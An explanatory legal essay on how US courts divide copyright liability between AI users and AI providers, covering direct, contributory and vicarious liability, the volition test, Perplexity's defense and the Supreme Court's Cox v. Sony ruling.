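# Dividing Legal Responsibility Between AI Users and AI Providers: Secondary Liability

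## The parties and the kinds of liability

Secondary liability makes one person or company legally responsible for a wrong that someone else committed. The owner of a concert hall can owe damages for a band's unlicensed songs, and an employer for an employee's careless driving. AI systems raise the same problem because nearly every output has at least two contributors, a user who asks for something and a company that built or runs the model. When the output infringes a copyright, hurts someone or gets into a computer without permission, courts have to decide whether the user, the company or both must pay. Most of the doctrine and litigation so far come from the United States, and judges have worked out the rules in most detail for copyright.

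Suppose a user pays for an online image generator, requests a picture of Darth Vader on a surfboard and sells it on T-shirts. Disney owns the character and gave no permission. No employee of the company that runs the generator saw the request or the picture.

Apart from the T-shirts, this example is close to a real dispute. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), which opened their suit against the image company Midjourney, describes subscribers who type a short request for Darth Vader or the Minions and get back a high-quality picture to download. Film characters are risky to request because a character sometimes has its own copyright protection, separate from any one film, as the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) explains. The owner still has to prove that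 the defendant copied the work and that the result is "substantially similar" to it. Evidence that the company trained its model on the work can help prove copying.

### The possible defendants

A *user* is the person or business that prompts an AI system or gives it a task. A *provider* develops an AI model or offers one to others as a service. A *deployer* is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product. In the example, the deployer might be a T-shirt shop whose website lets customers design a print with the image generator. A *hosted* model runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can see and stop individual requests. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it without the provider's involvement.

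| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | That the picture shows Darth Vader and is for sale | The prompt, the choice of picture, the sale | The price of the shirts |
| Deployer (the shirt shop's site) | What customers generally use the tool for; single orders if staff look | The site's design and advertising, its own checks, the printing | A margin on each order |
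| Hosting provider | That some users ask for film characters; single requests if staff search the records or an owner complains | The model, the checks on each request, the accounts | Subscriptions or fees per picture |
| Developer of an open-weight model | What went into the training; nothing about this request | The model, up to its release | Often nothing from this user |

One company can fill several of these roles. Midjourney trains and hosts its own model, and Disney and Universal's complaint against it suggests what a copyright owner will try to prove about such a company. On knowledge, the studios cite their cease-and-desist letters, which named particular characters, and a page on Midjourney's site that displays subscribers' pictures. On control, they allege that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and could block their characters in the same way. On earnings, plans cost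 $10 to $120 a month, and the company reportedly took in $300 million in 2024. The cheapest plan buys roughly 200 pictures a month, at about five cents each. This is the studios' account, and Midjourney has answered that there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

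In many cases the user is not the guiltier party, although the surfing Darth Vader example makes it look that way. Michael Goodyear's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) gives a contrary example. A student called Shane asks a chatbot for love song lyrics, sets them to music and posts a recording, which gets 100,000 views. The lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story", but Shane did not ask for that and did not notice the resemblance.

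How often this happens is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) reports that OpenAI has called infringing output "an unlikely accidental outcome" of a well-built system. It also cites a study that found significant copying in fewer than 2% of the pictures examined from the image model Stable Diffusion, though the researchers thought their method probably missed some. Sean Pager, in *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?*, reads later studies as showing that infringing output occurs with "nontrivial frequency". Even a rate well under 2% would mean a great many such pictures at a service with millions of users, and some of those users would be in Shane's position.

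### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

*Direct liability* is liability for a wrong that the defendant committed. Under the Copyright Act, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, "anyone who violates" one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights is an infringer. These include the rights to copy, adapt, perform and distribute a work.

The T-shirt seller is involved in two of these acts. The sale is easy to attribute to the user, who distributed the picture regardless of who made it. It is harder to decide who made the picture, because both the user's prompt and the provider's machine contributed to it. Courts settle such cases by asking whose "volitional conduct" caused the copy. National Law Review suggests that it might be the end user's, while Disney and Universal say that it is Midjourney's.

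The Copyright Act has no express standard for secondary liability. Federal courts developed two doctrines from common law and analogies to patent law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

*Contributory liability* is secondary liability for intentionally bringing about or assisting another's wrong. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* limited contributory liability for copyright infringement to two forms: inducement, which means encouraging infringement through specific acts such as advertising an infringing use, and providing a service tailored to infringement. Under this rule, a shirt shop that advertised "put any Star Wars hero on your chest" would risk liability, while one that offered a general design tool and didn't mention film characters would be much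 safer.

*Vicarious liability* is secondary liability for a wrong that the defendant could have controlled. In copyright law, the defendant must also have profited directly from the infringement. The defendant need not have known about the particular infringement, so courts have held the owner of an entertainment venue liable for what musicians played there. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) suggests that the doctrine could reach a company that hosts a model and charges for it. Hosting probably lets the company add safeguards, and the fee may count as direct profit.

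Both doctrines normally require an underlying wrong by someone else. If the user's picture were a parody that qualified as fair use, the copyright defense for certain unlicensed uses, the user would not have infringed, so there would be no user infringement for which the provider could be liable. But the owner does not have to sue the person who committed the wrong. In *Cox*, the music companies sued an internet provider over its subscribers' downloads.

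What the studios must prove depends on who made the copy. If Midjourney made it, the company is a direct infringer and the studios do not have to prove intent. If the subscriber made it, the studios must prove the subscriber's infringement and then inducement, tailoring, or control with direct profit. They have pleaded both direct and secondary claims, with the contributory claim included expressly in case Midjourney says its subscribers do the copying. Plaintiffs do not have to choose at the outset. In May 2026 a federal judge in California let direct and secondary claims over film characters go forward together against the Chinese company MiniMax, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

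### Standards of fault

The kinds of liability also differ in how much fault they require. Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays regardless of what they knew or how careful they were. Under *negligence*, a defendant pays for an injury they caused by taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have. Under an *intent* standard, a defendant pays only if they meant to bring about the wrong or to help someone else commit it.

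Liability for direct copyright infringement is strict, as Atkinson and Morrison note, so a court that found Shane to be the copier could hold him liable even though he didn't know the song existed. Contributory infringement requires intent. Vicarious infringement requires only control and profit, not intent or carelessness. Negligence matters mostly outside copyright, for instance when someone follows a chatbot's instructions and gets hurt.

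Somewhat oddly, the least sophisticated party faces the strictest standard if a court decides that it made the copy, while a company that knows far more about its model may escape liability because it did not intend the infringement.

### What a copyright owner can collect

A copyright owner who wins can ask for actual losses plus the infringer's profits. For a few dozen T-shirts, that would be a small sum. But the Copyright Act also allows statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, and the owner can choose them instead at any time before final judgment. The court may award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe the act was an infringement.

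State of mind therefore affects damages, even under strict liability. Shane could argue for $200. A person who typed "Darth Vader" would struggle to make that argument, as would a provider that continued after receiving a letter from the studio. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney's infringement was willful and seek up to $150,000 per work.

The amount depends on the number of works copied, not the number of copies. A user who copied one film owes one award, whether a picture from it went on one shirt or a thousand. A service that copied 100 works would owe between $75,000 and $3 million in the ordinary range, and as much as $15 million if it acted willfully. Music companies won a $1 billion verdict against Cox over thousands of works before the Supreme Court reversed it.

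If a user and a provider are both liable for the same infringement, the statute makes them liable "jointly and severally", meaning each owes the whole award. The copyright owner can collect it from whichever of them has the money, which will rarely be a user on the $10 plan. An owner may also prefer to sue the provider because an injunction against it can affect many users, while one against a T-shirt seller stops only that seller. The studios want an order barring Midjourney from offering its image service without copyright protection measures, which would change what every subscriber can make.

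### Where each party can prevent the harm

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) divide the making of an AI output into eight stages, from the original creative works through training and deployment to the user's prompt and later adjustments to the model. Different companies may handle different stages, and whoever handles a stage makes choices that affect whether the output infringes.

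A provider first chooses what to train its model on. It can leave out pictures of famous characters, or train largely on material it has licensed, as Adobe says it did for its Firefly image model. It is best to exclude a work before training, because removing it from a dataset is much easier than removing it from a trained model. After training, the provider can still adjust the model by rating prompts and outputs, to make it less likely to produce a recognizable Darth Vader. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of more than 150 US suits against AI companies, generally about training. Those suits concern the provider's own copying and don't settle who is liable for what a user later does with the model.

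While a request is running, a hosting provider can use a *filter*, meaning any measure on its side that blocks or alters prompts or outputs to prevent unlawful results. A prompt filter might reject the words "Darth Vader". This is easy to implement, but a user can get around it by describing a tall villain in a black helmet and cape, so a provider may also compare the finished picture with known characters. Neither check is reliable. Substantial similarity is a loose test that judges phrase in different ways, and the picture doesn't show whether the user wants a parody, a private joke or a product to sell. As Issues in Science and Technology points out, no provider can evaluate every possible prompt and output in advance.

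After the service produces an output, a hosting provider can keep logs of prompts and outputs, trace a complaint to an account, and suspend users who keep infringing. It can also repair the service. Goodyear proposes a duty to do so, called "notice-and-revision", under which a provider that learns of a specific infringing output must take steps to prevent similar ones.

The user has fewer ways to prevent infringement, but some are available to no one else. The user chooses the prompt, can inspect the result before using it, and decides whether to publish it. Only the user knows at the time of the request what the picture is for. Inspection works well for a famous character like Darth Vader but badly for an obscure illustrator's drawing, because the user has usually never seen the training data and may not know that the original exists. The user has the most control over publication. A picture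 that stays on the user's computer may still be an infringing copy, but it does far less damage than one on sale.

A provider that releases a model's weights loses most of its control over the model after release, while the user still makes the same three choices. The provider does not receive prompts, so it cannot filter them, log them or close a user's account, and it cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. It still decides how to train the model and what adjustments to make before release, but anyone with the files can retrain the model and undo some of those adjustments. It can also forbid infringement in the license, although it will seldom learn of a breach.

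Unlike the model's developer, a company that downloads the model and runs it for paying customers receives the prompts on its own servers. It can therefore filter and log them and ban users, as Midjourney can, and it collects the fees.

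## Who counts as the direct infringer when a model produces a copy

A court must decide who made a copy before it can tell which other rules apply. If Midjourney made the image of Darth Vader surfing, it is strictly liable unless it has a defense such as fair use, and Disney does not need to prove secondary liability. If the subscriber made the image, Disney can hold Midjourney liable only under secondary liability.

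Providers have had more to gain from showing that their users are the direct infringers since March 2026, when *Cox* made contributory infringement much harder for copyright owners to prove. Courts in New York used to hold a company contributorily liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it, so a provider could still be liable even if it showed that its users did the copying. *Cox* replaced that test with one based on intent.

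### Netcom, Cablevision and Aereo

Courts identify the copier by looking for volitional conduct, which means asking whose act caused the copy. The term is misleading because a defendant can act with volition without intending to infringe.

The idea comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, a 1995 decision by a federal court in California. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted writings by the church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. He used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through the provider Netcom, whose computers automatically stored each post for 11 days and passed it on to other servers. The copyright owners complained to Netcom and sued after it declined to cut Erlich off.

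The court held that Netcom was not a direct infringer. Although liability was strict, it still required "some element of volition or causation" (quoted in National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability*, 2026), and the court found none where a third party merely used the company's system to make a copy. It compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use. Under any other rule, every server that carried Erlich's posts would have infringed. The contributory claim against Netcom could still continue, because the complaint had put it on notice.

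*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision* after the cable company involved, concerned a remote video recording service. When a subscriber chose a program to record, Cablevision's system saved a separate copy for that subscriber on a hard disk at the company's facility. The television companies that sued claimed only direct infringement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the subscriber made the copy. It distinguished between asking an employee to make a copy on a machine and giving a command directly to a machine that carries it out automatically.

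The television companies objected that Cablevision chose which channels people could record. The court agreed that this brought the company closer to the copying than a copy shop would be, but not close enough to be directly liable, because Cablevision did not decide which programs the channels showed. Two qualifications in the ruling matter for AI. The court contrasted Cablevision's service with video on demand, where the company picks the individual titles, and it left open whether a company's contribution to a copy could be so great that the company is directly liable even though someone else made it.

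In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Aereo, which streamed broadcasts to subscribers from thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a broadcast, the system assigned that person an antenna, saved a personal copy of the program and streamed it a few seconds behind the live show. The design closely followed *Cablevision*, and nothing happened until a subscriber clicked. The majority reasoned that Congress had rewritten the Copyright Act in 1976 to cover early cable systems, which also picked up broadcasts and relayed them to paying customers, and that Aereo was too similar to them for the subscriber's click to matter.

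Justice Scalia's dissent would have applied the volition test and found Aereo not directly liable. It compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. It treated video-on-demand services differently because they choose the content.

The volition test survived *Aereo*. That case concerned the right to perform a work publicly, not the right to copy it, and the majority said that a user's involvement might matter for other kinds of service. Appeals courts have kept the test since. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore the Midjourney suit, looks for evidence that the defendant exercised control beyond the general operation of its system, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

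### Three prompts for a picture of Darth Vader

The machines in the older cases copied existing material unchanged, such as Erlich's posts and the Cablevision recordings, while an image model produces a picture that did not exist before the request. How those cases apply probably depends on what the user asked for.

Someone who types "Darth Vader on a surfboard" into Midjourney is like the Cablevision subscriber in some ways. The user picks the character and gives the command, and no employee steps in. According to National Law Review, a copyright owner could plausibly argue that a prompt designed to elicit a protected work supplies the user's volition. But the Cablevision subscriber recorded a program that Cablevision was already transmitting, while the Midjourney subscriber contributes a name and the model supplies the mask, the cape and the rest of the character Disney owns. A court could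 find that the user caused the copy and still hold Midjourney directly liable because its contribution was great enough, a possibility *Cablevision* left open.

Suppose the user types "a villain from a space movie on a surfboard" and gets Darth Vader, a character the user did not choose. Two Second Circuit decisions about unrequested copies suggest that the provider is the direct infringer. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), a music storage service automatically fetched album covers to go with its users' songs, and the court upheld a finding that the company had directly infringed the copyright in the covers. In *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), the court sent part of the case back because a website might have made extra copies of photographs without its users requesting them.

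The user in this example also has a better defense than the user who typed the name. The US Copyright Office, in deciding who can own AI-generated work, has compared a person who writes prompts to someone who hires an artist and gives general instructions. National Law Review suggests that a user with too little control over the picture to own it may also have too little to count as the direct infringer. If the provider is the direct infringer instead, the copyright owner would struggle to hold the user secondarily liable, because the user only receives the output and has no authority over the model.

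The third user uploads a still from a film and asks the model to put a surfboard under Darth Vader. The provider looks most like Netcom in this case, because the user chose the work and supplied a copy, and Darth Vader would be in the result even if the model had not been trained on the character. The provider's position weakens if the model adds protected material of its own. If the still showed only the helmet, for example, the model might fill in the rest of the costume, including the boots, based on its training. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, it would be hard to argue that the provider selected the helmet, which the user supplied, but easier to argue that it selected the boots, which the model added.

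### Perplexity's argument that users make the copies

Perplexity has made the volition defense central to several suits in New York. Its "answer engine" searches the web for pages relevant to a user's question and passes them, with the question, to a language model that writes an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Publishers say the answers sometimes reproduce their articles word for word.

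Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025, followed by the *New York Times* and *Chicago Tribune* in December and CNN in 2026. Britannica's complaint (2025) alleges copying at three points: when Perplexity's software crawls the publishers' websites, when the system feeds articles to the model, and when the model writes an answer that resembles them. Perplexity's volition argument concerns only the answers. Even if that argument succeeds, the company must still defend the claims over crawling and inputs, where it cannot easily say that a user did the copying.

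Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in April against the two newspapers, makes the argument most fully. Perplexity argues that the user's question starts an automatic process, and that the newspapers identify no act by anyone at Perplexity between the question and the answer. *Cablevision* held that building such a system and choosing what it could copy did not make the company the copier. Perplexity adds that its case is easier because the purpose of Cablevision's recorder was to make perfect copies, and the answer engine's is not.

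Perplexity also relies on the wording of the newspapers' test prompts. Some were requests for "the first five paragraphs" of an article, "exact passages", or the contents of a particular story. The company calls this "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behavior and says that the people who typed the prompts caused any resulting copying.

For prompts like these the argument has some force, since the user named an article and asked for its text. It is weaker when the user asked for something else. According to PPC Land's *CNN sues Perplexity for copying 17,000 works in landmark AI copyright case*, CNN alleges that a user asked one of Perplexity's products for a "sentiment analysis" and received the entire text of an article. Even this example is imperfect, because the prompt also told the system to "try other approaches".

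Perplexity suspects that the newspapers' own staff or lawyers typed the prompts. A newspaper does not infringe its own copyright by copying its own article. If Perplexity is right, and if the person who types the prompt makes the copy, the newspapers' examples may show no infringement by anyone, and so no wrong for which Perplexity could be secondarily liable. The same problem came up in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic over song lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the court did not decide whether prompts by the publishers' investigators could count as infringement by third parties. Copyright owners who expect to lose on volition will want evidence of what ordinary users typed.

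No judge appears to have ruled on Perplexity's volition argument as of early December 2026. The company first raised it against Britannica in November 2025. It repeated the argument in motions against the newspapers in February 2026 and again in April, after they amended their complaints, and against CNN in August, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports. Judge Loretta Preska has both the newspaper and CNN cases. Perplexity's April brief quotes her 2019 ruling that a platform's owner is not a direct infringer merely because others use the platform to make illegal copies. In the Britannica case, a different judge has given the parties until March 15, 2027, to exchange evidence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v. Perplexity AI*.

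Two rulings from the same New York court do not settle who counts as the direct infringer. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe authors' copyrights, according to Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. Perplexity says that the volition argument was not before Judge Stein in that litigation. In August 2025, Perplexity lost a motion against the publishers of the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post*, but that motion concerned whether the case belonged in New York.

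Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, predicted that the argument would probably fail on the motion to dismiss, but was less sure about later stages. On that motion, the judge must accept the publishers' factual allegations, and the publishers allege a good deal about how Perplexity designed its system.

### The argument that the provider assembled the library

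The publishers reply that Perplexity has already done most of the copying by the time a user asks a question. MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the two newspapers' opposition: "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated Plaintiffs' content". Britannica likewise objects to treating the inputs and outputs as separate pieces of technology.

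Pager turns this reply into a general rule. A provider that collects copyrighted works and makes them available for users to copy through the model acts with enough volition to be directly liable when an infringing output appears. The copyright owner must show that the work was in the training data, but if there is no direct evidence, a court can infer this from the provider's access to the work and telling similarities in the output. The user's liability depends instead on the prompt and the intent behind it. Both can directly infringe the copyright in the same picture, so holding the user liable doesn't prevent a court from holding the provider liable too.

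Perplexity's role differs from Cablevision's, although *Cablevision* is the obvious case to raise in its defense. Cablevision also decided what its customers could copy, but they recorded programs that other companies had scheduled, on channels that it had a license to carry. Perplexity allegedly took articles without permission, some from behind paywalls, and no one else put them in its system. A company that crawls much of the web does not pick titles one by one as a video-on-demand service does, but it has more control over its collection than Cablevision had over a network's schedule. Garhart adds that Perplexity deliberately built the systems that crawl, index and generate text, and that the company can have caused a copy even if no employee chose the article at the moment of the query.

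Pager's rule fits Perplexity more naturally than it fits Midjourney, because an answer engine retrieves actual articles. A trained image model holds numerical parameters, and although it can sometimes reproduce a training picture closely, it does not retrieve the picture from a collection. To apply the rule to Midjourney, a court would have to accept "library" as a description of what the model can produce. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, though under German law.

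The rule also has the drawback that liability depends on what went into the model, regardless of what the provider did afterward. A company with careful filters would be strictly liable to the same extent as a company with none, even when a user spent an hour getting around them. Even if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use, lawfully assembling the collection would make the provider strictly liable whenever a user extracts something from it.

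### When no one meant to copy

Shane, the student, asked the chatbot for a love song and got something close to Taylor Swift's "Love Story" without requesting that song. The chatbot's provider presumably tried to stop its model from reproducing lyrics. If a court decided that neither caused the copy, there would be no direct infringer and therefore no secondary liability.

A copyright owner is left without a defendant mainly when the output stays in the chat. Shane sang the lyrics and posted a recording, and those were Shane's own acts, for which liability is strict. One private copy does little damage, but a service that gives millions of people close copies of news articles could replace many subscriptions even if none of those people publish the copies.

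In Issues in Science and Technology, Goodyear traces how technology has made the direct infringer harder to identify. A person who copied a painting by hand was plainly the infringer. The answer was less obvious when several parties operated a machine, so courts developed the volition test to find the person responsible. Goodyear argues that courts applying the test to generative AI will often find no one, because the model determines the expression and neither the developer nor the user can predict it. He makes exceptions for users who deliberately seek an infringing output and for developers whose systems infringe most of the time.

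Goodyear would treat the AI system itself as the direct infringer by making it a fictitious legal person, like a corporation. The system has no money, so this is only a step toward holding the humans behind it liable. A user or provider that encouraged the infringement would be secondarily liable, as would a provider that failed in its duty of notice-and-revision. Goodyear prefers this to automatic liability for providers. He thinks automatic liability would discourage new companies and entrench rich ones, and might not prevent much infringement if developers cannot fully control their models.

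The premise is open to doubt. Copyright law has never required an infringer to know what they were copying. In 1976 a New York court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", even though it accepted that he had copied the song subconsciously. Nor does an infringer need the creative control that would make them an author, since a person can infringe by photocopying a novel. A court that took volition to mean causation could find that the provider caused Shane's lyrics, much as MP3tunes caused the copying of album covers that no user had requested, and there would then be no gap in direct liability to fill.

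A court may also hesitate to invent a new legal person. Corporations exist because legislatures allowed people to create them, and they can own property and pay judgments. Masnick and Moody report in *Perplexity stories* that the Ninth Circuit, in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), treated a person, not the AI agent, as the one who gains access to a computer under the federal hacking law.

Treating the model as the direct infringer could also lead to the result Goodyear wants to avoid. If subscription fees count as direct profit, a company that hosts a model could be vicariously liable for every infringing output, however hard it tried to prevent infringement.

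The most serious difficulty with Goodyear's 2024 essay is that its duty to revise a model after notice rests on a test for contributory liability that *Cox* has since replaced. A provider that ignored a complaint about Shane's lyrics would no longer be contributorily liable for that reason alone. Congress would probably have to create the duty by statute.

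## Contributory liability and the dual-use defense

Before March 2026, every federal appeals court that had considered contributory liability for copyright infringement applied a test of knowledge and material contribution. Under that test, a copyright owner could build much of a case by sending a letter about the infringement. The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Cox v. Sony*, relying on three of its earlier cases, about a silent film, a video recorder and file-sharing software. People could use each of these lawfully or unlawfully. The video recorder case established copyright law's *dual-use defense*, under which a company is not liable merely for selling a product that has a substantial noninfringing use, meaning a significant lawful one.

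### The film and the video recorder

In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the Supreme Court held a film company liable for theaters' infringing showings of its film. The Kalem Company had made a 15-minute version of *Ben Hur* without permission from the novel's publisher and sold it to distributors. Theaters then showed it to paying audiences, which infringed the publisher's right to dramatize the book. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes the Court's explanation that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that a buyer plans something unlawful is not enough to make the seller responsible, but Kalem had advertised the film for exactly this kind of showing.

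In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), Universal and Disney argued that Sony was liable for selling the Betamax, the first video recorder for the home, because people infringed copyright when they used it to record television programs. The same two studios later sued Midjourney. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and stores had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The justices first voted 5 to 4 against Sony, but Justice O'Connor reconsidered, the Court heard the case again, and Sony won 5 to 4.

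The majority borrowed a rule from patent law about "staple articles of commerce", which are ordinary goods with many uses. *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* gives the example of salt tablets that fit a patented dispenser. If the patent owner could stop other companies from selling the tablets, it would control the market for salt, which it did not invent. Universal and Disney would similarly have gained control over video recorders if the Court had held Sony liable for selling them.

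Under the Court's version of the rule, a product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had two such uses. One was recording programs whose copyright owners did not mind, including the major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, who testified that home recording helped families watch his program together. The other was recording a program to watch later, which the Court held was fair use even when the owner objected. The Court did not ask whether most recording was lawful, although the appeals court had ruled against Sony partly because it thought infringement was the recorder's main use.

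Courts had little occasion to apply the rule at first. Menell and Nimmer (2007) describe 1984 to 2000 as a period of "relative dormancy" for it, which ended with the file-sharing cases.

### Napster and "simple measures"

Appeals courts meanwhile used the knowledge test, which the Second Circuit had stated in *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971). Knowingly making a material contribution to infringement was enough for liability, so a copyright owner did not have to show that the defendant had encouraged it.

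The Ninth Circuit used a form of this test against Napster in 2001. Napster's software let people copy songs from each other's computers. The songs never passed through the company's servers, but the servers held an index of them, so Napster could find a particular song and remove it from the list. The court held that Napster could be contributorily liable if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act. *Sony* did not protect the company, because the court read that case as limiting what a seller could be presumed to know, and Napster had actual knowledge. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting injunction.

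In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued over search results that led people to unauthorized copies on other websites. The Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a computer system is contributorily liable if it knows that specific infringing material is available through the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access. This test would have helped the studios in their suit against Midjourney, since they had sent letters and rejecting prompts that contain "Darth Vader" is a simple measure.

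### Grokster and inducement

After Napster shut down, two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed file-sharing software that worked without a central index. Neither company could control how people used it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies under *Sony* because people could also use the software to share files lawfully.

The Supreme Court reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It explained that under *Sony*, a court cannot presume that a company intends infringement merely because it sells a dual-use product, but may still consider other evidence of intent. A company is liable for the resulting infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim through its statements or other active steps.

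The evidence of the two companies' intent came from their business as a whole. They had tried to attract former Napster users, a group known to want free music. They had not tried to develop filters. They sold advertising, so their revenue grew as people used the software more. The Court added in a footnote that the lack of filters would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

*Grokster* did not clearly settle whether the older knowledge-based test survived. The Court cited *Gershwin* with apparent approval and said that *Sony* had never ruled out other fault-based rules from the common law, so appeals courts kept applying the test. Band (2026), in *Cox v. Sony*, argues that *Grokster* had already replaced knowledge with intent and that these courts misread it.

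### The facts and ruling in Cox

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. The record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor, whose software detected people sharing copyrighted songs and traced the activity to an internet address. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, temporarily cut off service after further notices, and considered closing the account after 13.

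Cox closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The record companies also pointed to statements by employees who did not want to lose subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious verdict because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory verdict and reasoned that supplying a product to someone known to use it for infringement is culpable enough for contributory liability. It also ordered a new trial on damages.

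All nine justices voted to reverse, though two disagreed with the majority's reasoning. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing inducement, as in *Grokster*, or a service tailored to infringement, which the majority defined as one with no substantial or commercially significant noninfringing use.

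Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions, and internet access has many lawful uses. Citing *Kalem*, *Sony* and the footnote in *Grokster*, the majority held that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it cannot be enough. On this reasoning, the employees' statements and the 32 closed accounts did not help the record companies, because they suggested that Cox cared more about revenue than about infringement, but not that it wanted its subscribers to infringe.

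### The parallel with patent law

The two forms of liability match two provisions of the Patent Act of 1952. Under 35 U.S.C. § 271(b), anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent" is liable as an infringer. Section 271(c) covers the sale of a component that the seller knows to be "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing a patent. It excludes staple articles that have a substantial noninfringing use.

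The Copyright Act has no such provisions. The majority reasoned that Congress usually says so when it wants to impose secondary liability, and was "loath" to go beyond the forms its precedents had recognized. Ochoa observes that this applies limits Congress wrote into the patent statute to the Copyright Act. The 1976 House report on the Copyright Act, which Ochoa quotes, suggests that Congress expected contributory infringers to remain liable. It gives the example of someone who rents out a lawful copy of a film for unauthorized public showings.

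The parallel is also imperfect because a part made for a patented machine may fit only that machine and so have no other use. A video recorder or an image generator can copy almost anything, including works whose owners do not object, so it will nearly always have some lawful use. Fewer defendants are therefore likely to be liable under the tailoring test in copyright than in patent law.

The phrase "tailored to infringement" is also new. The majority attributed the idea to Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, but she did not use the word "tailored" or say there were only two ways to prove contributory liability. Goldstein objects that the majority treated two different ideas as one. Whether a product has a substantial lawful use is an objective fact about the product, which the Court used in *Sony* to protect competition but treated in *Cox* as evidence of the seller's intent.

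### Sotomayor's concurrence

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off contributory liability without explaining why. She pointed out that *Grokster* expressly preserved common-law rules based on fault, including *aiding and abetting*, which makes a person who helps another commit a wrong liable for it.

Sotomayor would require intent to help the wrong succeed, relying partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case about terrorist content on social media. But she would let a court infer intent from knowledge in some cases. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen. Boyden (2025) had already argued in a brief to the Court that knowledge itself is the required state of mind.

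Even under Sotomayor's standard, the record companies had too little evidence. Cox could tell from a notice which connection someone had used, but not who had used it. The infringer in a family home could have been any member of the household, or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were hospitals, universities and smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own. Sotomayor concluded that the record companies had shown at most indifference.

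Sotomayor's other objection concerned the safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from copyright liability if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. She argued that a provider with no realistic risk of liability has no reason to adopt such a policy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer who says that a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would no longer be of any use to a company in its position.

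The majority replied that the safe harbor is only a defense and does not make anyone liable. Under the statute, failing to qualify for it "shall not bear adversely" on a company's argument that it did not infringe. This is a sound answer to the claim that the 1998 law itself required liability, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered internet providers protection from a liability they did not face.

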